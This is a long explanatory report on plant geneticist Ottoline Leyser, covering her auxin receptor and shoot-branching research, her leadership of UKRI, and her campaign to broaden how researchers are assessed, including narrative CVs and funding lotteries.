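# Ottoline Leyser: plant biologist and chief executive of UK Research and Innovation

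## Who is Ottoline Leyser, and how did she come to lead UKRI?

Dame Ottoline Leyser (born 1965) is a British plant geneticist, Regius Professor of Botany at the University of Cambridge and a former chief executive of UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public funder of British research. As a scientist, she is known for her work on auxin, a hormone that helps to coordinate plant growth, and on what determines which buds grow into branches. She directed the Sainsbury Laboratory, a plant science institute in Cambridge, from 2013 to 2020, then ran UKRI until June 2025. For much of that time she also campaigned to change research culture, meaning the incentives, habits and working conditions that shape how people do research and who stays in it.

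### Cambridge and Indiana

Leyser studied natural sciences at Newnham College, Cambridge, specialised in genetics and graduated in 1986. In the Node's *An Interview With Ottoline Leyser* (2011), she traced her choice of field to an undergraduate course on development, the process that turns a fertilised egg into a whole organism. Fruit fly geneticists were then transforming the study of animal development by collecting mutants and tracing deformities in the embryos back to the genes responsible. Plant scientists had a long tradition of genetics but had hardly begun to use it this way. Leyser also found plants more interesting than animals because plants with identical genes can grow into very different shapes depending on their surroundings.

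In Leyser's final year, *Arabidopsis thaliana*, a small weed of the mustard family, was beginning to look like a useful model organism for plant research, as the fruit fly was for animal research. Ian Furner had recently returned to Cambridge from the United States with some of the seed, and Leyser did her PhD with him. Her thesis (1990) dealt with "fasciated" mutants. A shoot grows from a small zone of tissue at its tip called the meristem, which has slowly dividing stem cells in the middle and faster-dividing cells around the edge that form new leaves. Fasciated mutants cannot limit the number of stem cells, so the meristem becomes huge and the plant develops abnormally. Leyser also studied the part that cytokinin, another plant hormone, played in their condition.

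While Leyser was still a student, the main British funder of plant science began paying researchers to join American Arabidopsis laboratories and then return to Britain. She won one of these fellowships and spent 1990 to 1993 in Mark Estelle's laboratory at Indiana University, looking for the gene whose mutation made a plant resistant to auxin. After another year with Furner in Cambridge, she took a lectureship at the University of York.

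### York and GARNet

She stayed at York for sixteen years, as a lecturer from 1994, a reader (the rank below professor) from 1999 and professor of plant development from 2002. Her group there helped to identify the receptor that plant cells use to detect auxin.

York was also the first base of the Genomic Arabidopsis Resource Network, or GARNet. By 2000 an international consortium had nearly finished sequencing the Arabidopsis genome, but a complete list of genes would be of limited use to a laboratory that could not afford the equipment to study thousands of them at once. Leyser led a successful bid to the Biotechnology and Biological Sciences Research Council (BBSRC) to fund shared services. *How to build an effective research network* (Parry, Benitez-Alfonso and colleagues, 2020) describes these services. Nottingham measured which genes were active in a sample and handled the computing,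 Cambridge analysed proteins, Rothamsted analysed the small molecules of metabolism, and the John Innes Centre in Norwich produced mutant plants and clones. Leyser coordinated the first four-year phase with Karin van de Sande.

According to *Communal weeding* (2000), a report of GARNet's first annual meeting, the grant was worth £4 million, and more than 200 researchers came to York in October 2000 to hear what it would provide. In the network's newsletter, *GARNish* (2004), Leyser called the project "so useful to the UK Arabidopsis community". She had an obvious interest in thinking so, but teams at Edinburgh, Warwick and Cardiff kept it going after her, running it in turn until 2020. From 2004 GARNet had to compete for money with ordinary research proposals, which, as Parry and colleagues pointed out, meant drawing funds away from the scientists it existed to help. It failed to win further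 support from July 2020, when BBSRC was part of UKRI and Leyser had been UKRI's chief executive for only a few days.

Leyser also served the British Society for Developmental Biology as a committee member, then treasurer and later chair. The society awarded her its Waddington Medal in 2020, and its announcement, *Waddington Medal Winner 2020* (2020), mentions her service to the field before listing her prizes.

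### The Sainsbury Laboratory

The Sainsbury Laboratory is a research institute of the University of Cambridge that studies how plants grow and develop. The Gatsby Charitable Foundation, one of the Sainsbury family's charities, funds it and gave £82 million for the building, which stands in the university's Botanic Garden. David Sainsbury has a particular interest in plant science. An older Sainsbury Laboratory, in Norwich, studies plant disease.

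Sources differ on whether Leyser left York in 2010 or 2011. This report uses the dates on her University of Cambridge departmental page, *Professor Dame Ottoline Leyser*, which has the York post ending in 2010 and the Cambridge one starting in 2011. The move was gradual. In October 2011 she told the Node that part of her group was still in York, because some people did not want to leave and an Arabidopsis experiment lasting ten generations was halfway through.

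She arrived as associate director under Elliot Meyerowitz, an American pioneer of Arabidopsis genetics, and succeeded him as director in 2013. The plan was for about twelve groups of ten people each, with some 30 support staff. Groups had a size limit because Leyser thought very large ones fragment an institute, and she wanted people to work across groups. Biologists and computer modellers were to collaborate from the start, because she thought that once a system has many parts that feed back on one another, nobody can predict its behaviour well enough to plan a good experiment without a model.

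By 2020 Leyser had run an organisation of roughly 150 people, in one building, with one generous private funder. UKRI is not much like that, so the case for appointing her had to rest partly on other things.

### Honours and policy work

In 2007 the Royal Society elected Leyser a Fellow and gave her its Rosalind Franklin Award. The University of York (2007) singled out the discovery of the auxin receptor when it announced the fellowship. She became a CBE in 2009, and the US National Academy of Sciences elected her in 2012. These honours were mostly for science, but her 2017 damehood (DBE) had a wider citation, for services to "plant science, science in society and equality and diversity in science".

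The last part of that citation refers to years of public work. Leyser compiled the book *Mothers in Science* because she was frustrated by the common belief that a research career rules out children. She told the Node that combining the two was perfectly possible "because men have been doing it for centuries", and that the real difficulty for parents of either sex was finding flexible time over the following twenty years. In 2016 she led a Royal Society project, *Parent, Carer, Scientist*, which collected 150 scientists' accounts of how they managed. In its introduction, quoted in Times Higher Education's *Ottoline Leyser* (2020), she warned that a "narrow workaholic focus can be unproductive".

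Her policy posts go back to 2009, when she joined the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent body that examines ethical questions in biology and medicine. She sat on its working party on biofuels, chaired its project on research culture, which reported in 2014, and left the council in 2015. In 2017 she joined the Council for Science and Technology, which advises the prime minister. By 2020 she also chaired the Royal Society's science policy committee and sat on the council of BBSRC, which is part of UKRI.

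### What UKRI is

UKRI began work in April 2018 under an act of Parliament passed the year before. It merged nine public bodies: seven research councils, each responsible for a group of disciplines; Research England, which funds research in English universities; and Innovate UK, which supports businesses. The business department oversaw it until 2023, when the new Department for Science, Innovation and Technology took over. Jack Grove (2025) recalled in *Ottoline Leyser* that the main aim of the merger was to get the research councils to work together better, which the geneticist Paul Nurse had urged in a 2015 review.

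UKRI's *Corporate Plan 2020–21* (2020) gives the core research and innovation budget of each part in the year Leyser arrived:

| Part of UKRI | What it supports | Core budget, 2020–21 (£ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Arts and Humanities Research Council | Arts and humanities | 104 |
| Biotechnology and Biological Sciences Research Council | Non-medical biology, including plants and farming | 351 |
| Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council | Engineering, physical sciences | 803 |
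| Economic and Social Research Council | Social and economic research | 162 |
| Medical Research Council | Human health | 637 |
| Natural Environment Research Council | Environmental science | 301 |
| Science and Technology Facilities Council | Particle physics, astronomy, large shared facilities | 451 |
| Research England | Research and knowledge exchange in English universities | 1,671 |
| Innovate UK | Business innovation | 1,154 |

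Universities receive this money through two main channels. The research councils, with about £2.8 billion between them in the table, mostly award competitive grants. A team proposes a project, other specialists review it, and the council funds the highest-rated proposals. Research England pays block grants, which a university can divide among its researchers and departments without seeking approval for each project.

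The size of a block grant depends largely on the Research Excellence Framework (REF), a periodic assessment run jointly by the higher education funding bodies of the four UK nations. For each subject, a university submits published work and other outputs, evidence that its research has had effects outside academia, and a description of its research environment. Expert panels grade the submissions, and funding then depends on both the quality and the volume of the research. Research England uses the results to allocate funding in England, while its counterparts in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland make their own allocations. When Leyser took over, universities were already preparing their submissions for REF 2021, and the next chance to make major changes to the rules would come with the following exercise.

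UKRI's total budget for 2020–21 was £9,074 million. This included the core budgets, buildings and equipment, £435 million of overseas aid for research, and £1,370 million from a productivity fund held by the Treasury. Without the last two items, it was about £7.3 billion, close to the £7 billion a year reported in Times Higher Education's *Dame Ottoline Leyser to head UKRI* (2020) and most other coverage at the time. In the year before Leyser arrived, UKRI made 3,829 research and innovation grants and supported about 54,000 people, according to its *Annual Report and Accounts 2019-20* (2020).

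UKRI's first chief executive was Sir Mark Walport, who had previously been director of the Wellcome Trust, a large medical research charity, and the government's chief scientific adviser. He got the new organisation running, but the councils had made little progress towards working as one. Stuart Taberner, a former UKRI director who had moved to the University of Leeds, told Times Higher Education in July 2020 that collaboration was "pretty low" outside a few large funds set up for the purpose, and that UKRI would have failed if this did not change within a few years.

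### The appointment

Walport announced in September 2019 that he would retire the following year. In January 2020 the government extended the deadline for applications to succeed him, amid reports that Dominic Cummings, Prime Minister Boris Johnson's chief adviser, was unhappy with the shortlist. That February, Times Higher Education's *Who will succeed Mark Walport at UKRI?* (2020) named four possible candidates, none of them Leyser, with the government's chief scientific adviser, Sir Patrick Vallance, as favourite.

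Alok Sharma, the business secretary, appointed her on 14 May 2020. According to the government's press release, *Dame Ottoline Leyser appointed new CEO of UK Research And Innovation (UKRI)*, she was to guide a planned rise in public and private research and development spending to 2.4% of national income by 2027. The release contained little about why ministers had picked her. Sharma spoke mainly about the pandemic and the importance of science, but Amanda Solloway, the science minister, gave as a reason that Leyser had run a "highly collaborative lab". UKRI's chairman, Sir John Kingman, gave the fullest explanation two months later in his introduction to UKRI's annual report. He called her an "outstanding choice" because of her experience and her commitment to strengthening research culture and to equality, diversity and inclusion.

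Research leaders welcomed the appointment, among them Fiona Watt, head of the Medical Research Council, who praised Leyser's example at the Sainsbury Laboratory. Watt was about to work under her, and the Science Media Centre, which collected the reactions, noted that everyone it quoted could be thought to have a stake in the matter. Leyser found the decision hard because it meant stepping back from research and teaching, but she concluded that she "could make more of a difference at UKRI" (Academy of Medical Sciences, *Professor Dame Ottoline Leyser DBE FRS FMedSci*). Cambridge released her on secondment, and she started on 29 June 2020, working from home because Covid restrictions had closed the office.

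Cummings reportedly influenced the choice, but how much is unclear. That July, Times Higher Education wrote that many people believed he had strongly influenced the selection, and five years later Grove wrote in the same magazine that he had "reputedly" chosen her himself. Neither article identified anyone with direct knowledge of the decision. Leyser would have been a slightly odd choice for him. Dorothy Bishop, an Oxford psychologist who had attended a meeting of scientists that Cummings chaired in Downing Street, said he believed that good research comes from a few lone geniuses, and called this the "antithesis" of Leyser's view. But he was known to want research funding shaken up, and she wanted that too.

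## What did her research find out about how plants branch?

A growing shoot tip holds back many of the buds below it, which is why gardeners cut off the leading shoot to make a plant bushier. In the 1930s Kenneth Thimann and Folke Skoog traced the effect to auxin. When they cut the tip off a broad bean plant, the side buds grew, but when they put auxin on the stump, the buds stayed dormant.

Auxin travelling down the stem stops buds growing indirectly, not by entering them. When later experimenters put radioactively labelled auxin on the stump, the buds stayed dormant although no label built up inside them. Auxin placed directly on a bud does not stop it growing either. In *Strigolactone Can Promote or Inhibit Shoot Branching*, Shinohara, Taylor and Leyser (2013) also called it a paradox that active shoot tips make and export a lot of auxin themselves, which seems to protect them from auxin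 coming from elsewhere.

Leyser has studied how cells detect auxin and how auxin in the stem can control a bud without entering it. Biologists now have a fairly good answer to the first question. The second is harder, and her answer is still partly a hypothesis.

### How a cell detects auxin

Auxin works largely by changing which genes are active. Proteins called auxin response factors can switch on a large set of genes, but a family of repressors, the Aux/IAA proteins, normally stops them. Another protein, TIR1, is part of a complex that attaches a chemical tag to other proteins so that the cell breaks them down. When auxin is present, TIR1 binds the Aux/IAA repressors and the complex tags them. The cell then destroys the repressors, and the genes switch on.

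Leyser's group in York worked out part of this with the group of Mark Estelle, her former supervisor in Indiana. In *Auxin regulates SCFTIR1-dependent degradation of AUX/IAA proteins*, Gray, Kepinski and colleagues (2001) connected auxin to the destruction of the repressors through TIR1. But nobody knew what detected the auxin, or how many steps lay between its detection and TIR1.

TIR1 is itself the receptor for auxin, with no steps in between. Two papers in the same issue of *Nature* reported this: Kepinski and Leyser (2005), in *The Arabidopsis F-box protein TIR1 is an auxin receptor*, and Dharmasiri, Dharmasiri and Estelle (2005), in *The F-box protein TIR1 is an auxin receptor*. Estelle's team used a pull-down assay, which uses one protein to fish others out of a mixture. They found that auxin binds directly to the complex containing TIR1 and makes TIR1 and the repressors stick together,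 without any lasting chemical change to either. *A Receptor for Auxin*, an essay on the two papers, adds that TIR1 responds to auxin even when it is made in animal cells, so another plant protein is unlikely to be detecting the auxin. Crystal structures later showed auxin sitting in a pocket of TIR1 underneath the repressor, where it works rather like glue. Credit for finding the receptor belongs to both groups, which were also in touch with each other. Estelle's paper thanks Kepinski and Leyser for discussions.

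Chen, Qi and colleagues (2025) showed in *TIR1-produced cAMP as a second messenger in transcriptional auxin signalling* that destroying the repressors is not enough for a normal response to auxin, though textbooks had treated it as the whole mechanism for almost twenty years. TIR1 also makes cyclic AMP, a small molecule that relays signals inside animal cells. When they altered TIR1 so that it could no longer make cyclic AMP, auxin still triggered the destruction of the repressors at the normal rate, but most of the usual genes responded weakly or not at all, and side roots and root hairs did not develop properly. They then attached an unrelated enzyme that makes cyclic AMP to a repressor that TIR1 cannot destroy, and the genes still came on. TIR1 is still the auxin receptor, as discovered in 2005, but the account of what it does next has changed.

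### The bushy mutants

None of this explains the side buds, because auxin from the stem does not reach them. The best clues about them came from mutants. The *max* mutants of Arabidopsis (for "more axillary growth") are short and very bushy, and *Multiple pathways regulate shoot branching* (Rameau, Bertheloot and colleagues, 2015) lists similar mutants in pea, rice and petunia. Some of these plants, including *max4*, cannot make a certain hormone, while others, including *max2*, make it but cannot respond to it. In 2008 two teams, neither of them Leyser's, identified the hormone as strigolactone.

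Plants detect strigolactone much as they detect auxin. Strigolactone binds to a receptor called D14, which works with MAX2, a protein of the same general type as TIR1, to mark a few other proteins for destruction.

Strigolactone seemed to relay auxin's signal into the bud, so that auxin itself didn't need to enter. Auxin in the stem increases the activity of genes for making strigolactone, which can travel up the plant and can stop a bud growing when applied to it. But in 2006 Leyser's group found that the stems of the bushy *max* mutants carry about 25% more auxin than those of normal plants, and that their cells have more PIN1, the protein that pumps auxin out. Another mutant, *tir3*, is also bushy but has only about a quarter of the normal auxin transport. Any theory has to explain why both more and less auxin transport can go with more branches.

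### Buds competing to export auxin

Leyser's explanation uses canalization, an idea Tsvi Sachs had developed to explain how plants form veins. Auxin at first seeps from where there is a lot of it (a source) towards where there is less (a sink). Cells along the way respond by putting more PIN1 into the side facing the sink. That increases the flow, which leads to still more PIN1, until a narrow channel of cells carries most of the auxin.

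Suppose that a bud has to export auxin to keep growing. Auxin in the stem can then control the bud without entering it. The bud is a source of auxin and the stem is a sink. If the stem already contains a lot of auxin from the shoot tip, very little flows out of the bud, so the feedback never starts and the bud stays dormant. If the tip is cut off, the stem's auxin drains away towards the root and the bud can start exporting.

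An earlier version of the theory, from 2006, assumed that the stem could carry only so much auxin and that the shoot tip used up the capacity. Prusinkiewicz, Crawford and colleagues (2009), in *Control of bud activation by an auxin transport switch*, showed that this assumption was unnecessary, which was just as well, since other researchers had found that the stem was not full. Przemyslaw Prusinkiewicz, a computer scientist in Calgary, and Leyser designed the study together. Their model treats a bud or a section of stem as if it were one large cell. If $P$ is the amount of PIN1 on the side of the bud facing the stem, and $\Phi$ is the flow of auxin from bud to stem, then

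$$\frac{dP}{dt}=\rho\,\frac{\Phi^n}{K^n+\Phi^n}+\rho_0-\mu P$$

The first term is insertion driven by the flow. Its fraction is close to 0 when the flow is small, one half when $\Phi=K$, and close to 1 when the flow is large, and $n$ sets how sharply it rises. The second term, $\rho_0$, is a small amount of insertion that happens regardless of the flow, and $\mu P$ is removal. If auxin flows from stem to bud instead, the first term is zero.

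Shinohara and colleagues later used $\rho=2.7$, $\rho_0=0.1$ and $\mu=1.8$ for a normal plant. PIN1 settles at the level where removal balances insertion. With no flow, that is 0.1/1.8, or about 0.06. With a flow so large that the fraction is effectively 1, it is 2.8/1.8, or about 1.56. Halving $\mu$ to 0.9, which is roughly how the model represents a plant without strigolactone, doubles both levels, to about 0.11 and 3.11.

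The doubling at the bottom matters most, because it makes the feedback easier to start. The flow depends on PIN1 in turn:

$$\Phi=T(c_bP-c_sP')+D(c_b-c_s)$$

Here $c_b$ and $c_s$ are the auxin concentrations in the bud and stem, $P'$ is the PIN1 pumping auxin back into the bud, $T$ is the efficiency of the pumps and $D$ is the rate of diffusion. For simplicity, this example holds auxin at 10 in the bud and 8 in the stem, and uses the 2013 values for the other parameters ($T=0.5$, $D=0.02$, $K=0.5$, $n=4.5$). With normal removal, the flow settles at about 0.1, which is too little to trigger much insertion, so PIN1 stays near 0.06 and the bud stays dormant. With removal halved, the flow starts at about 0.15. That adds slightly more PIN1, which increases the flow and so adds more PIN1, until PIN1 reaches about 3.1 and the bud becomes active.

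This accounts for the two kinds of bushy mutant. In a *max* plant, PIN1 stays in the membrane longer, so almost any bud can start exporting. In *tir3*, too little PIN1 is assumed to get into the membrane, so each growing shoot exports too little auxin to hold back its neighbours.

Simulations with two competing buds also gave an unexpected explanation for why the top shoot usually dominates. Whichever bud began exporting auxin first prevented the other from doing so, wherever it was on the stem. If both began at nearly the same time, both continued. So the main shoot dominates because it was there first, not because it is at the top. This fits old experiments on cut stems with two branches, in which the lower branch sometimes dominates.

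Prusinkiewicz and colleagues chose numbers without physical units for the model because nobody had measured several of the rates, and they reported that very different values could give similar results. This makes the mechanism robust, but it also makes the model easy to fit, so a good fit is weaker evidence for the mechanism. They also examined real buds. Three days after they removed the shoot tip, the stems of newly active buds had an average of 4.9 cells per microscope field with PIN1 at the lower end, against 1.4 in dormant buds. Canalization would produce this difference, but the result would look much the same if buds began exporting auxin because they were growing. The theory also requires cells to respond to the flow of auxin, and no one had found anything in a cell that could measure a flow.

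### A strange prediction

Shinohara and colleagues looked for a better test of the model: a prediction that nobody would make without it. They varied each of the model's 14 parameters in turn and compared the results with the mutants. Thirteen could make the simulated plant bushier, but only a lower rate of PIN1 insertion matched *tir3*, and only a lower rate of PIN1 removal matched the plants without strigolactone. This suggested that strigolactone works by speeding up the removal of PIN1.

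They then mapped the number of branches against both rates. Branching was high wherever removal was slow, as expected. It was also high along a ridge where insertion was low, even if removal was fairly fast. Beyond the ridge there was no branching, because buds could not export enough auxin to grow. A plant with both the *max4* and *tir3* mutations would start in the region of slow removal. Adding strigolactone should move it through a valley and then over the ridge, so as the dose rose, the plant should have fewer branches, then more, then fewer again.

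To test this, they grew 18 plants per treatment for eight weeks in jars of agar containing between 10 nanomolar and 1 micromolar of GR24, a synthetic strigolactone.

| Plant | What is different about it | Effect of increasing GR24 |
|---|---|---|
| Wild type | Nothing | Slightly fewer branches, not statistically significant |
| *max4* | Makes no strigolactone | Steadily fewer branches |
| *tir3* | Low auxin transport | More branches at 10 nanomolar, fewer at higher doses |
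| *max4 tir3* | Both | Fewer at 10 nanomolar, back to the untreated number at 50, then fewer again |

The double mutant behaved as the model predicted. This is hard to explain if strigolactone simply stops buds from growing, and it is probably the best evidence for Leyser's theory. The result for *tir3* alone is a little less convincing than it looks, because the researchers had placed that mutant at the top of the ridge, where more strigolactone should only have reduced branching, and had to move it down the slope afterwards to fit the increase. Very high doses also made *tir3* plants grow badly in general, so at those doses it is difficult to separate an effect on branching from an effect on health.

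The same paper reports that GR24 reduced the amount of PIN1 in the cell membrane in cut stems within 40 minutes, and within 10 in one experiment. It had no such effect in *max2* plants, which cannot respond to strigolactone, but it still worked when a drug had stopped the cells from making new proteins. The dose was 5 micromolar, five times the highest dose in the branching test, so the speed may not be typical of a living plant. But the results suggest that strigolactone can act on PIN1 without first switching genes on.

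### The case for BRC1

Many plant scientists were not persuaded. Coombs (2013) explained in *Transforming a Stem into a Bush* that critics disputed both that the flow of auxin controls PIN1 and that a bud must export auxin before it can grow. They also had a good alternative explanation, based on a gene called *BRC1*, which is active in buds and makes a protein that controls other genes and restrains growth. Arabidopsis plants without *BRC1* are bushy. Strigolactone increases the gene's activity, and in pea it does so even when cells cannot make new proteins, which suggests a fairly direct connection. Perhaps strigolactone enters the bud, turns up *BRC1* and stops growth there, and changes in auxin transport are a side effect.

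This account is simpler, but it has trouble explaining some experiments on pieces of cut stem. Strigolactone has little effect on a bud that is alone on its piece of stem. If there are two buds, it usually stops only one, which can be either the upper or the lower. A hormone that acted only by inhibiting growth inside each bud ought to slow both. Another problem is that *BRC1* activity is neither necessary nor sufficient to stop a bud, as the 2017 paper *BRC1 expression regulates bud activation potential* states in its full title. Some buds stay dormant without the gene, and others grow while it is highly active.

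Both theories could be true. Shinohara and colleagues had suggested that *BRC1* might lock in an outcome that auxin transport had already determined, and in 2015 Rameau and colleagues thought both mechanisms were probably at work.

Two later studies strengthened the case for a separate auxin route. In *Connective auxin transport contributes to strigolactone-mediated shoot branching control* (2019), van Rongen, Bennett and colleagues removed three other auxin pumps, PIN3, PIN4 and PIN7, which help move auxin between the buds and the main stem. This made strigolactone mutants less bushy but had no effect on *brc1* mutants. If strigolactone acted only through *BRC1*, the two kinds of mutant should have responded alike.

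That study came from Leyser's laboratory, as did most of the evidence for the theory. *Strigolactones inhibit auxin feedback on PIN-dependent auxin transport canalization* (Zhang, Mazur and colleagues, 2020) came from a different group. They put auxin paste on the side of pea stems, and over about five days the cells formed narrow channels rich in PIN1. When the paste also contained GR24, the channels did not form. In wounded Arabidopsis stems, mutants lacking strigolactone regrew more veins than normal plants, while plants forced to make extra strigolactone failed to reconnect their veins. So strigolactone interferes with canalization. But these experiments were mostly about veins, and the group proposed a somewhat different mechanism, in which strigolactone blocks auxin's influence over where PIN proteins go.

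### One model for both

By September 2025, Leyser's group had combined the two mechanisms in a single model (Nahas, Bridgen and colleagues, 2025, *A BRC1-modulated switch in auxin efflux*). In this model, strigolactone still speeds up the removal of PIN1, but it also increases *BRC1* expression, which reduces the small background leak of auxin that a bud needs to start canalization. *BRC1* therefore affects how well each bud competes, and the auxin network determines the outcome.

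Some of their results support a role for *BRC1* quite strongly. They used a mutant whose cells behave as if strigolactone were always present. A single bud on a piece of its stem did not grow during the ten-day experiment, but removing *BRC1* and a closely related gene restored growth completely. On pieces with two buds, however, the mutant without these genes still behaved differently from other plants without them. One bud still often suppressed the other, so strigolactone was doing something else as well.

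To test whether that something was the removal of PIN1, they replaced a stretch of the PIN1 protein with the matching stretch of PIN3, which strigolactone does not affect. The altered PIN1 stayed in the membrane when they added GR24, and in the two-bud experiments the plants mostly behaved as the model predicted. But whole plants with the altered protein had only modestly more branches than normal, far fewer than plants without *BRC1*. The removal of PIN1 may not matter much in an intact plant, or the altered protein may have hidden the effect because it was also bad at transporting auxin. Plants with the altered PIN1 and no *BRC1* still responded slightly to GR24, so either the alteration did not work fully or there is a third route.

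Researchers therefore now debate how much each mechanism contributes rather than which one is right, and the altered PIN1 was not a clean enough test to settle that. Nahas and colleagues still call canalization a hypothesis. They do not know how strigolactone removes PIN1, or how *BRC1* would reduce the leak of auxin, since earlier searches in Arabidopsis had not found auxin pumps among the genes *BRC1* controls.

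Leyser now studies how the supply of nitrate, a source of nitrogen in the soil, affects branching in Arabidopsis, according to her University of Cambridge page. She was drawn to plants because identical genes can produce such different shapes, so this work is a natural next step. If her theory is right, a shortage of nutrients can raise strigolactone throughout the plant and so limit how many buds grow, while local conditions, such as how much light each bud gets, help determine which ones grow.

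## What did she want to change in how researchers are judged?

Leyser believes that Britain judges its researchers and universities on too few things. She held this view well before she ran UKRI. In 2013 and 2014, she chaired a Nuffield Council project that gathered scientists' views on how the system affected them and their work.

### The Nuffield project

Earlier council inquiries had found that scientists were under pressure to oversell the practical value of their research. Leyser's steering group, which included staff from the Royal Society and four other scientific bodies, wanted to know what other effects the system was having. It ran an online survey that drew 970 responses, held 15 university events with about 740 speakers and participants, and met funders, publishers and social scientists.

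The findings are in the Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *The culture of scientific research in the UK* (2014). Nearly everyone (94%) thought that applying for funding was very competitive, and 77% thought the same of jobs and promotions. Opinions differed on whether this was good for science:

| | Good for the quality of science | Bad for it |
|---|---|---|
| Competition, according to men | 45% | 38% |
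| Competition, according to women | 35% | 49% |
| The REF | 25% | Almost 40% |
| The way scientists are assessed for promotion | 22% | 54% |

Many more respondents, 71%, were in favour of peer review. Some 58% knew of scientists who had felt tempted or under pressure to compromise their standards, and 26% had felt this themselves, including a third of those under 35.

Many respondents blamed the need to publish in journals with a high impact factor, a figure based on how often researchers cite a journal's papers. They thought the REF was largely responsible for this pressure, although its panels had instructions to ignore impact factors. The REF also accepted datasets, software and patents, but few researchers seemed to know this or to believe that a panel would rate such work highly.

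This is weak evidence of how common the problems were, because people chose whether to take part and those with a grievance probably had more reason to. More than half the respondents worked in bioscience and 30% were postdoctoral researchers, though the report noted that these groups also make up a large share of university science. The integrity figures need particular care, because the survey did not ask what the tempted scientists went on to do, and many of the 58% could have had the same few colleagues in mind.

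The report suggested that funders and universities should judge a researcher's record broadly, reward good peer review and challenge the idea that people who leave academia have failed. It also suggested that publishers should find ways to print a wider range of sound research, and that researchers should use broad criteria when they sit on panels. In a press release from the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, Leyser said she was struck that almost all the participants had similar worries and that they all thought the causes were out of their hands or somebody else's job.

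A few months later, in *The culture of scientific research*, Joynson and Leyser (2015) went slightly further than the report, writing that the main risk was thought to be strong competition combined with "a narrow range of assessment methods". Cornelia Lawson, one of the article's referees, similarly wrote that people disliked competition because of problems with funding, assessment and careers, not because it was bad in itself.

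### Her argument

Leyser gave MPs a full version of her argument on 17 June 2025, shortly before she left UKRI (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2025). She said research will always be competitive because there are far more exciting ideas than money to fund them. To make the competition fair, funders and universities have reduced the criteria to a few things that people consider objective, such as publications and previous grants. Everyone then has to produce those things, which puts researchers under more pressure, makes their work more alike, and counts against anyone who has spent time doing something else. It also rewards people for things other than their reason for entering research, which in her view is usually a wish to make the world better.

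She thinks the same has happened to universities. They compete for block grants on the same criteria, so they grow more alike. The grants also depend on volume, which gives universities a reason to keep hiring. "We are destroying the diversity in our university system," she told Grove.

The weak point is the assumption that broader criteria would be fairer to people the system now overlooks. Joynson and Leyser reported that some participants thought formal assessment had helped to reduce bias against women. They also cited a consultation in which 57% of respondents opposed more use of metrics, often because they feared it would harm women and other under-represented groups. Both views could be right, because a short list of criteria leaves out a lot of good work, but a long one gives a panel more discretion, which it can use to favour people like its own members.

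The Nuffield findings also suggest that broadening the REF's rules further may do little unless people trust the panels to follow them, because the 2014 rules were already broader than researchers believed.

### CVs and careers

UKRI used to ask grant applicants to list their publications and previous grants. Under Leyser it moved to a narrative CV, in which applicants describe what they have contributed to research or innovation, how they have supported the people around them, what they have done for the wider research system, and how they work with people outside it. They have to back this up with evidence.

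Leyser's main aim is to let people move between universities, companies and government without ruining their chances of a grant. According to figures in the Nuffield report, only about 4% of science PhD graduates reach a permanent academic post with a substantial research component, so most careers in science already lead elsewhere, and she wants it to be normal to return to academia. She thinks people who move connect universities to industry and policy better than most schemes designed to do so, because they take their skills and contacts with them. Her example was Lord Vallance, the science minister, who has worked in universities, industry and government.

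She gave the MPs no evidence that narrative CVs had changed who wins grants. Such CVs may also favour people who write well. When the committee's chair, Chi Onwurah, asked whether the best applicants are the best researchers, Leyser replied that there was "a significant overlap in the skillset". But she also told the hearing that applicants now use AI to improve their prose. A well-written narrative is therefore weaker evidence of ability than it used to be.

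### Lotteries and anonymous applications

In 2024 UKRI and DSIT set up the UK Metascience Unit to run experiments on how research funding works. Leyser told MPs about trials of partial lotteries and anonymous applications.

In a partial lottery, a panel funds the applications that everyone agrees are outstanding, rejects the weak ones and draws lots among those in between. Onwurah wanted to know whether this sent money to people who would not otherwise have got it. The trials "deliver what they deliver", Leyser said. Nobody could answer the question properly because there was no control, so nobody knows whom the panel would have chosen without the draw. On diversity, she said that lotteries helped a bit but had limited power, and that an unlucky draw could make the figures worse.

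For a better test, the panel could rank the middle group as usual, put the ranking aside and then hold the draw. But that would give up one advantage of a lottery, which is that the panel can skip the ranking.

The results that followed in July 2025 mostly support her account. The Natural Environment Research Council (NERC, 2025) compared four rounds of a scheme with a partial lottery, held in 2023 and 2024, with four rounds of the schemes it replaced. Each set of four rounds had about 600 applications. The table shows how many percentage points behind each group's success rate was. NERC also calculated what a draw near the middle of the likely range would have produced.

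| Gap in success rate | Old schemes | New scheme, actual draw | New scheme, typical draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women behind men | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Other ethnicities behind white applicants | 16 | 9 | 12 |
| Disabled behind non-disabled applicants | 15 | 7 | 8 |

All three gaps shrank, but by no more than chance could produce. The numbers were also small. Only about 10 applicants to the old schemes had declared a disability. The new scheme had about 60 applicants from ethnic minorities, for whom the actual draw differed from a typical one by roughly two grants. For women, a typical draw would have been no improvement on the old schemes. NERC had changed other things at the same time, including the scoring, so the lottery may not have caused the rest of the reductions. Even a lottery among all the fundable proposals would have done little to close the gaps, because they had mostly arisen earlier,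 when the panel scored the applications.

The evidence on anonymity comes from New Horizons, a scheme run by the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council. According to UKRI (2025), its two rounds attracted almost 2,000 applications, and differences in success rates between groups tended to be smaller than in comparable schemes where reviewers knew applicants' names. Any effect was strongest for ethnicity. UKRI called the evidence for both interventions "not definitive".

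In the first round of New Horizons, the panel learned who the applicants were after ranking the proposals, so that it could consider whether each team could do the work, but it changed nothing as a result. This is slightly awkward for the narrative CV, which is based on the idea that knowing more about applicants leads to better decisions. Anonymous review is based on the opposite idea. UKRI could sensibly use the two methods for different kinds of grant, but Leyser presented them to MPs as parts of the same reform and did not discuss the conflict.

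In *Metascience comes of age*, an article on the unit's first year, James Coe doubted the logic of lotteries. He argued that if a panel can rank two proposals, even by a small margin, they must differ in some way. But another result he reported is a good argument for lotteries. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the consistency of reviewers' scores was 0.4 with three reviewers and 0.7 with nine. With only three, a small difference in score could easily reverse if different people reviewed the proposals.

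The unit has since grown and has £49 million to spend between 2026 and 2030, according to UKRI's *UK Metascience Unit*. Its main subject until 2028 is how AI is changing science, including whether AI can help assess proposals.

### Do women do worse?

Allison Gardner, a Labour MP, told Leyser that women find it much harder to get funding. Leyser replied, "That is actually not true." She said that women's applications succeed as often as men's across UKRI's portfolio, and "pretty much" in every discipline, but that fewer women apply.

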